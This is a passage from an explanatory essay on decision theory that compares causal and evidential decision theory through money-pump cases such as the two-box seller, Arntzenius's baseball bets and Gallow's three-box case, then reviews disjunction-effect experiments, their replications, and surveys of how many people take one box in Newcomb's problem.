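To see where the other 75 cents comes from, suppose the buyer thinks he is equally likely to buy either box, and that whenever the seller is wrong, she has predicted that he would buy the other box. The first box is then full 25 per cent of the time when he buys it and 75 per cent of the time when he buys the second. His overall figure of 50 per cent is the average of the two, and three quarters of it comes from the times he buys the second box.

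Even if followers of CDT are hard to predict, as a defender might argue, the seller can profit from a small edge by adjusting the prize. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. The causal value of one of the boxes is then at least 5 cents, but the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. By October 2020, one online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61 per cent more often than it had lost.

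The buyer can profit by tossing a coin to choose a box. If the seller expects him to buy one but cannot foresee the toss, he finds $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. She can respond by watching him and emptying both boxes if he tosses a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose the dollar he pays for a box, so under CDT he should choose without it. Neal replies that using CDT to reason about Newcomb insurance leads to a kind of mental coin toss, so forbidding randomisation there amounts to forbidding the use of CDT. He suggests that the same may be true of the seller's offer, but does not claim to have proved it.

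Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. He knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents as a result, so he pays. He could have kept his 20 cents by refusing both offers.

CDT already gives different advice at different times in Newcomb's problem. It recommends committing to one box before the prediction and taking both afterwards, because the agent can influence the prediction only before it is made. Between Monday and Tuesday, however, the buyer learns nothing and loses no influence over the boxes, so Oesterheld and Conitzer think the inconsistency in the buyer's case is much harder to excuse.

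But a causalist can defend Monday's payment. If the buyer cannot control what he will do on Tuesday, it is sensible to pay 20 cents to avoid an average loss of 25 cents, and EDT would recommend this to anyone who expected to follow CDT the next day. The certain loss therefore comes from his willingness to buy a box on Tuesday, which the original offer already tested.

One way to change CDT is to have the buyer follow the policy he would have committed to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the 20 cents, because buying nothing dominates paying to cancel. But he would still lose money on the original offer, which involves only one choice. This version also makes advice depend on irrelevant events. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor studies her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have committed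 to at her first decision, she should take one box, because she made the peppermint decision before the prediction. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would come after the prediction, and she should take both boxes.

Another way is to let the buyer use several sets of probabilities and judge each act by the set that is worst for it. On one set the first box is probably empty, and on another the second is, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that is better by $1,000 whatever the probabilities are. This rule keeps dominance for causally independent cases, but judging acts by their worst estimates generally violates P2.

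### Baseball bets against EDT

Frank Arntzenius constructed a case in which it is EDT's followers who lose money. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) describes a series of ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game, and the agent must bet on one of the teams every time.

| Bet | The Yankees win | The Red Sox win | Average |
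|---|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees | $1 | −$2 | $0.70 |
| Back the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win or lose it. EDT recommends the Red Sox either way, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. So she backs the Red Sox every time and should expect to lose $7 over the series. According to Meacham, a follower of CDT ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees every time and should expect to win $7.

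His account of CDT assumes that the agent still uses the 90 per cent figure after hearing the prediction. Gallow's advice about oracles was to hold fixed whatever the choice does not affect, including how a game will turn out. If the agent is sure that she will back the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she can infer that the Red Sox will win, and CDT then recommends backing them instead. So CDT may not recommend the Yankees every time, but EDT's expected loss of $7 does not depend on whether it does.

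Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price have defended EDT, and Oesterheld and Conitzer cite them for the view that an agent's perspective should change when she receives this kind of news. Before the predictor speaks, a policy of backing the Yankees is evidence that she will hear good news more often. Once she has heard the news, her choice is no longer evidence about what it will be. Among people told they will win, those who back the Red Sox get $2 and those who back the Yankees get $1. Among people told they will lose, those who back the Red Sox lose $1 and those who back the Yankees lose $2. Yankees backers do better over the series only because they are told they will win nine times out of ten, while Red Sox backers are told this one time in ten.

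Causalists similarly explain that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem are richer because they usually find more money in front of them. An evidentialist can accept this kind of explanation for the baseball bets and still reject it for Newcomb's problem. The bettor has heard the prediction, but the agent facing the opaque box has not, and among people with the same information as that agent, those who take one box still do better on average. But the evidentialist can no longer claim that the theory whose followers end up richer is always the right one.

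### If agents could bind themselves

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that many losses of this kind would disappear if agents could bind themselves, that is, irrevocably commit to a future course of action. One of their examples involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. To Eve, each piece is worth its share of the whole apple, which is worth 1. But if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10 for her.

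Eve can reason by cases about each piece. If she accepts infinitely many of the others, refusing this one will not save her. If she accepts only finitely many of the others, accepting this one does no harm. Accepting it is better in both cases, so she accepts every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to taking only the first hundred pieces, she could safely enjoy nearly all of the apple.

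Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve's ruin does not count against standard decision theory, because it only illustrates how useful it would be for her to be able to bind herself. Meacham uses the name "Binding Principle" for the general claim that a theory's counterintuitive results do not count against it if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

The principle would excuse some of CDT's failures. Suppose that the man fleeing Death starts halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, five hours later. Each step towards one city makes him think that Death is waiting there, so he turns back. If he follows CDT, he wanders for four hours, which he could avoid by binding himself to one destination.

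But the Binding Principle helps EDT more than CDT. An evidentialist could bind herself to backing the Yankees before the first announcement, so the principle would also excuse her baseball losses. A causalist cannot always avoid losses by binding herself. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its prediction before she was born, nothing she binds herself to can affect it, so she still takes both boxes and usually finds the opaque one empty. A causalist who accepted the principle could therefore no longer cite the baseball bets in reply to the complaint that one-boxers are richer.

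Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision problem. A theory's performance in that problem doesn't excuse its advice in the original one. He compares the principle to the claim that CDT's instability doesn't matter because a coin would remove it. A person who knew everything would also avoid many bad results, but this doesn't excuse a theory's advice to people who know less.

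He does accept a weaker principle. If no decision theory could avoid a bad result without binding, the result should not count against any particular theory. But Meacham describes a theory that avoids these losses without binding, which he calls committal decision theory. Let P₀ be the agent's initial probabilities and *D*₀(*w*) the value she initially gives to a world *w*. For every complete strategy π, she calculates

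Σ P₀(*w* if she follows π) · *D*₀(*w*)

and then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. The "if" can be causal or evidential. She need not have made a plan or have unusual willpower, because the theory tells her only what to do now. It resembles UDT 1.1, and it also lets what she has learned affect her acts, since a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs.

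Many people have asked Meacham why an agent should follow her initial beliefs instead of her present ones. He replies that anyone who asks this assumes that standard theory is right about what is reasonable now. His reply answers the charge that committal decision theory is incoherent, but someone who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging will still say that the theory requires her to do something she now knows is worse for her. Meacham has proved that an agent can avoid the losses without binding. This defeats the Binding Principle, but it does not show that rationality requires her to avoid them.

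He acknowledges that committal decision theory has bad results of its own. An alcoholic enjoys the company at her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory tells her to go, even though she expects to drink.

### What a predictable loss shows

Weatherson points out that for almost any two decision theories, someone can describe a case in which one does better on average than the other. So the fact that a theory's followers sometimes earn less proves little. It matters more whether they earn less when given the same opportunities. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can attribute their lower earnings to the predictor, who usually left their opaque box empty.

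Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a case in which a follower of CDT has no such excuse. An agent may take one of three boxes, A, B or C. If the predictor expects her to take A, it puts $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If it expects B, it puts the money in C and the bill in A. If it expects C, it puts the money in A and the bill in B. Whichever box she takes, there is an 80 per cent chance that the predictor expected it and a 10 per cent chance that it expected each of the other two.

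The agent tells an assistant to fetch A. The assistant rules out C and offers to fetch B instead for $60. Let *a* be her probability that she will stick with A. Ignoring the fee, the causal values are

*U*(A) = $70 · *a* − $70

*U*(B) = $70 · *a*

B is better by $70 whatever *a* is, so she pays. The boxes are worth nothing on average, because the money and the bill are equally likely, so she loses $60 on average. She could have had B for free by asking for it at the start and refusing to switch. But if she had asked for B, the assistant would have offered her C for $60, and she would have paid. Gallow's own stable theory gives the same advice as CDT at the second stage, because B is better whichever box she expects to take.

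Someone who refused to switch would have faced the same boxes with the same contents, so the agent cannot blame her opportunities for the result. Gallow still thinks each of her choices is rational. He compares her to a community whose members each act in their own interest and together ruin a shared resource. Her earlier and later selves are like separate people who cannot coordinate, much as Buchak said of Rhoda. Gallow accepts that a causalist who uses this defence can no longer object to EDT on the ground that its followers lose money over a series of choices, for example by paying to keep a box closed.

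An agent could also avoid these losses by accepting that rationality requires her to carry out the best plan she could have made at the start. Gallow notes that causalists and evidentialists are equally free to accept or reject this requirement. Losses that build up over several choices are therefore mainly evidence about whether agents should keep to plans, and much weaker evidence about how they should weight the cases within a single choice.

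The two-box seller's original offer is harder for a causalist to explain, because the buyer makes only one choice and has no earlier plan to keep. The seller also doesn't punish him for following CDT, since she fills the boxes by the same rule for everyone and he can decline without losing anything. A causalist can insist that the buyer was right to expect a profit of at least 50 cents, because his choice could not change what was in the boxes, but as soon as he has paid his dollar, the buyer himself thinks the box he bought is worth only 75 cents.

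## How people reason when they do not know which case holds

Most people who take one box in Newcomb's problem have never heard of EDT. They may have a sound intuition that the theory explains, or they may not have thought through what could be in the box. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir argued for the second explanation in 1992. They had found that people often choose the same act whether they know that an event has happened or know that it has not, but choose a different act when they do not know. They called this the disjunction effect, and it violates Savage's sure-thing principle.

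### The holiday and the second gamble

In one study, Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer would end the next day, but they could pay $5 to keep the price open for one more day. One group of 67 imagined that they had passed, another 67 that they had failed, and a further 66 that they would get their result just after the offer ended but before the extra day ran out. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) report the results in *Reason-based choice*.

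| Choice | Passed | Failed | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the holiday | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Do not buy it | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Pay $5 to decide later | 30% | 31% | 61% |

Their explanation is that people look for a definite reason to act. A student who has passed can treat the holiday as a reward, and one who has failed can treat it as a consolation. A student who does not know her result has neither reason yet, although she will learn it long before the trip begins.

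These percentages come from different students, so they do not prove that anyone was inconsistent. Perhaps many students wanted the holiday only if they had passed, and many others only if they had failed. Paying $5 to wait would then have made sense. To check this, the researchers asked another 123 students about both results. Two thirds gave the same answer each time, so only a third had a reason to wait for the result, yet 61 per cent waited.

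But about 30 per cent of students paid to wait even when they knew their result, so they must have had some other reason to delay. If hardly anyone belonged to both groups, the two groups together could account for everyone who waited. If they overlapped only by chance, they would account for about 53 per cent. The holiday study is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than it first appears.

The other study avoids this problem because the same 98 students answered every version. They imagined that they had played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and decided whether to play it again. When they imagined having won, 69 per cent accepted. A week later they imagined having lost, and 59 per cent accepted. Ten days after that they imagined not knowing the result, and only 36 per cent accepted. About 40 per cent of the students accepted both when they imagined a win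 and when they imagined a loss. Of those, 65 per cent refused when they did not know the result, which made this the most common pattern of answers.

Shafir and colleagues again explain this by the lack of a definite reason. A player who has won will still be ahead if she loses the second gamble, and a player who has lost has a chance to recover. The researchers gave 171 people, in three groups, a modified version in which the first gamble paid either $600 or $300, so players would finish ahead whatever happened and had the same reason to play again in both cases. The second gamble was accepted by 75 per cent of those who had won $600, 69 per cent of those who had won $300 and 73 per cent of those who did not know how much they had won.

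The kind of risk aversion that Buchak defends does not easily excuse the students who refused. Suppose that Rhoda values every dollar equally and, as before, has the risk function *p*². The table shows how much she values each option, counting the money from both gambles.

| What she knows | Play again | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| She won | $175 | $200 |
| She lost | −$125 | −$100 |
| Nothing | −$12.50 | −$25 |

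Rhoda plays again only when she does not know the result, which is the reverse of the students' pattern. A milder aversion to risk would not produce their pattern either. To play again after either result, she needs *r*(½) to be above ⅓. To play again without knowing, she needs *r*(¾) + *r*(¼) − *r*(½) to be above ⅓. If *r* gets steeper as the probability rises, as hers does, the second quantity is never smaller than the first. A defence of the students would have to assume that they do not value every dollar equally.

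### Which effects survive

Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated both studies with 890 people recruited online. They measured each effect with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0, if people's choices are unrelated to what the researchers told them, to 1, if the relationship is as strong as possible. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Problem | Original | Replication |
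|---|---|---|
| Paying to wait before buying the holiday | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.32) | 0.30 (0.24 to 0.37) |
| Playing the second gamble | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.39) | 0.11 (−0.07 to 0.20) |

The replication found the holiday effect but not the gamble effect, whether each person saw one version of a problem or all of them. The interval for the gamble is consistent with a small effect or none. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt and classes the outcome as mixed. The gamble result is a problem for Tversky and Shafir, because the gamble was their clearer example of people violating the sure-thing principle. The holiday effect could partly reflect an ordinary wish to put off a decision.

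*Weighing waiting* gives another reason to doubt that uncertainty explains the delay. In its experiments, when waiting carried a small penalty, people waited about equally often whether or not the information was certain. When the penalty was large, they waited much less often if the information was uncertain, the opposite of what Tversky and Shafir's account predicts. Related studies had found that people often delay because a choice is difficult.

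A 1998 study by Anthony Bastardi and Shafir is harder to explain this way. About 91 per cent of participants chose to buy a CD player when they knew they would also have to pay $90 to repair their amplifier, and even more did when a warranty covered the repair. When they did not know whether the warranty was still valid, only 26 per cent bought the CD player straight away, and nearly 70 per cent waited to find out. Few of those who waited can have needed to know, since about nine in ten participants would have bought the CD player even if the warranty had expired.

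### Removing the uncertainty

Tversky and Shafir thought that people facing uncertainty are reluctant to work out what each outcome would mean for them. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), they report that people follow the sure-thing principle once they become aware of what they would prefer given each outcome. This suggests that people can correct the error, but it does not explain why they make it. They might find it hard to consider several cases, or to consider cases that may not be real.

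The economists Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa separated these explanations in 2019 with a task about buying a company. In a simple version of the task, the company is worth either $20 or $120 to its owner, with equal probability, and 50% more to the buyer. The buyer names a price without knowing the value, and the owner sells if the price is at least the company's value to him. An offer of $20 succeeds only if the company is worth $20 to the owner, so it earns $10 half the time, or $5 on average. An offer of $120 always succeeds, but it loses $90 on the cheap company and gains $60 on the expensive one, for an average loss of $15.

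Suppose that both companies exist and the buyer must offer the same price for each. An offer of $20 earns $10 in total, and an offer of $120 loses $30. These totals are double the earlier averages, so the best price is still $20. The buyer also still has to consider two companies. More people found the best price when both companies were real, so people have trouble with the uncertainty itself, not only with the number of cases.

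Ignacio Esponda and Vespa studied problems in which a choice affects the payoff in some cases but not in others. People made fewer of the usual mistakes when the researchers directed their attention to the cases where the choice mattered, both in auctions, where people often bid too much, and in problems about gambles with unknown odds. In these experiments nobody's choice was evidence about which case held, so EDT and CDT agreed about what people should do. The two theories can disagree in the problems where Shafir and Tversky had people respond to another player or a predictor, because a choice there can be evidence about which case holds.

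### Cooperating until the other player's move is known

Shafir and Tversky also had 80 people play a series of prisoner's dilemmas on a computer for real money, against a different person each time. Sometimes the players learned the other person's move before choosing. They cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew the other person had defected, 16 per cent when they knew the other person had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they did not know. Since 3 and 16 add up to 19, in at least 18 per cent of the games the player must have cooperated without knowing the other's move but defected after learning it, whichever move it was.

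*Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky's paper on these games, treats this as a failure to consider each branch of the decision. An evidentialist can explain it without assuming any failure. If a player thinks that other students reason much as she does, then until she learns what the other player did, her own cooperation is a sign that the other player has cooperated too. With a strong enough correlation, EDT therefore recommends cooperating before she learns the other player's choice and defecting afterward, just as it recommends taking both boxes after looking inside.

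This explanation does not extend to the holiday or the gamble, because buying a holiday is not a sign of having passed an exam. Shafir and Tversky's account covers all these problems, but the failure to replicate the gamble result has weakened that advantage. The problems also may not share one explanation, since the same people could reason carelessly about holidays and sensibly about other players.

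Some researchers describe such data with the mathematics of quantum theory. Yukalov (2020), in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, uses it as a technical language without assuming that people are quantum devices. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, prove that a model using ordinary probability can match any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, so these three rates alone give no reason to prefer the quantum description.

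### How many people take one box

In Shafir and Tversky's version of Newcomb's problem, a fictitious computer program predicted each person's choice from a database of earlier players. They used this setup to rule out the idea that the choice could affect the prediction, but 65 per cent of the 40 participants still took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if one could influence something without believing that one can.

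*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* compares this result with two earlier ones and adds two new experiments. In 1974, after an article about the problem, 652 readers of *Scientific American* wrote in with their choices. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study, with 19 people.

| Group | People | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers | 652 | 74% |
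| MacCrimmon and Larsson | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky | 40 | 65% |
| First new experiment | 99 | 85% |
| Second new experiment | 92 | 34% |

In the new experiments, a game show contestant can take or refuse $1,000. A machine has already put $1 million in her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse, so refusing is equivalent to taking one box. In the first experiment, the researchers asked participants to work out the payoffs only when the machine was right. In the second, they also asked about the payoffs when it was wrong, and they added a sentence explaining that the machine bases its prediction on information collected before the show. They think the extra questions mattered more than the added sentence, because Shafir and Tversky had included a similar explanation and most of their participants still took one box.

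The cause of this reversal is uncertain. The researchers also switched to a different recruitment website, so three things changed at once. In both experiments they excluded about 71 per cent of recruits, and most of those who remained had followed the instructions and answered every comprehension question correctly. Requiring correct answers to more questions could have changed who remained in the sample as well as how those people thought. At the least, a large majority for one box in a survey may depend on the survey's wording.

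### What the psychology can show

A causalist can use these results to explain why one-boxing is popular without accepting that it is rational. If people take one box because they have not considered that the money is either already there or not, then their intuition is poor evidence for EDT. Neal describes how his predictors work partly so that uncertainty alone does not push readers towards one box.

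The philosopher Dilip Ninan, whom *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites, offers an explanation of one-boxing that doesn't depend on faulty reasoning. He thinks that anyone facing Newcomb's problem should give some small probability to her choice affecting the contents of the box. With the usual prizes, CDT then recommends taking one box if this probability is above about one in a thousand, as it did for Neal's chooser who might be a simulation. A person told that a machine has made two million predictions without an error could easily doubt the instructions enough to exceed that threshold, and she would then take one box while following CDT.

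Ninan also points out that people do not have the same intuition in medical cases with a similar structure, like that of the smoker with the gene. This is evidence that one-boxers are not simply following EDT. An evidentialist who accepts the tickle defence can reply that the smoker already knows about her craving, while the person facing the boxes may have no comparable knowledge.

None of these explanations refutes the evidentialist's argument. Someone can take one box for a bad reason even if a good reason exists. Evidentialists who have studied the problem have thought through both cases. They disagree with causalists about how to weight them, and an experiment on inattentive students cannot settle that disagreement.

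The people who took both boxes may have been confused too. The researchers asked participants to imagine they had forgotten their choice and say which one they would rather discover they had made. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the $1,000 hoped to learn that they had taken it. A causal decision theorist would normally hope to learn that she had refused it, because she would then almost certainly be a millionaire. Perhaps these participants wanted to hear that they had done what they considered sensible. But if they missed the difference between a good choice and good news, they did not take the money for the reasons that causal decision theorists usually give.

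Evidentialists and people who have not thought the problem through can both take two boxes when they know what is inside and one box when they do not. Researchers could better tell the two groups apart by pointing out to each one-boxer that she would take both boxes in either case, and seeing whether she changes her mind. The second new experiment came close to this by making people work out all four payoffs first, and 31 of the 92 still gave up the $1,000. Some people who discuss decision theory as a hobby are also confident one-boxers. In a poll of LessWrong readers described in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, 77 per cent of respondents were at least 80 per cent confident in taking one box. The poll does not show whether they are right, but many of them had probably met the argument that the money is already in the box or not.
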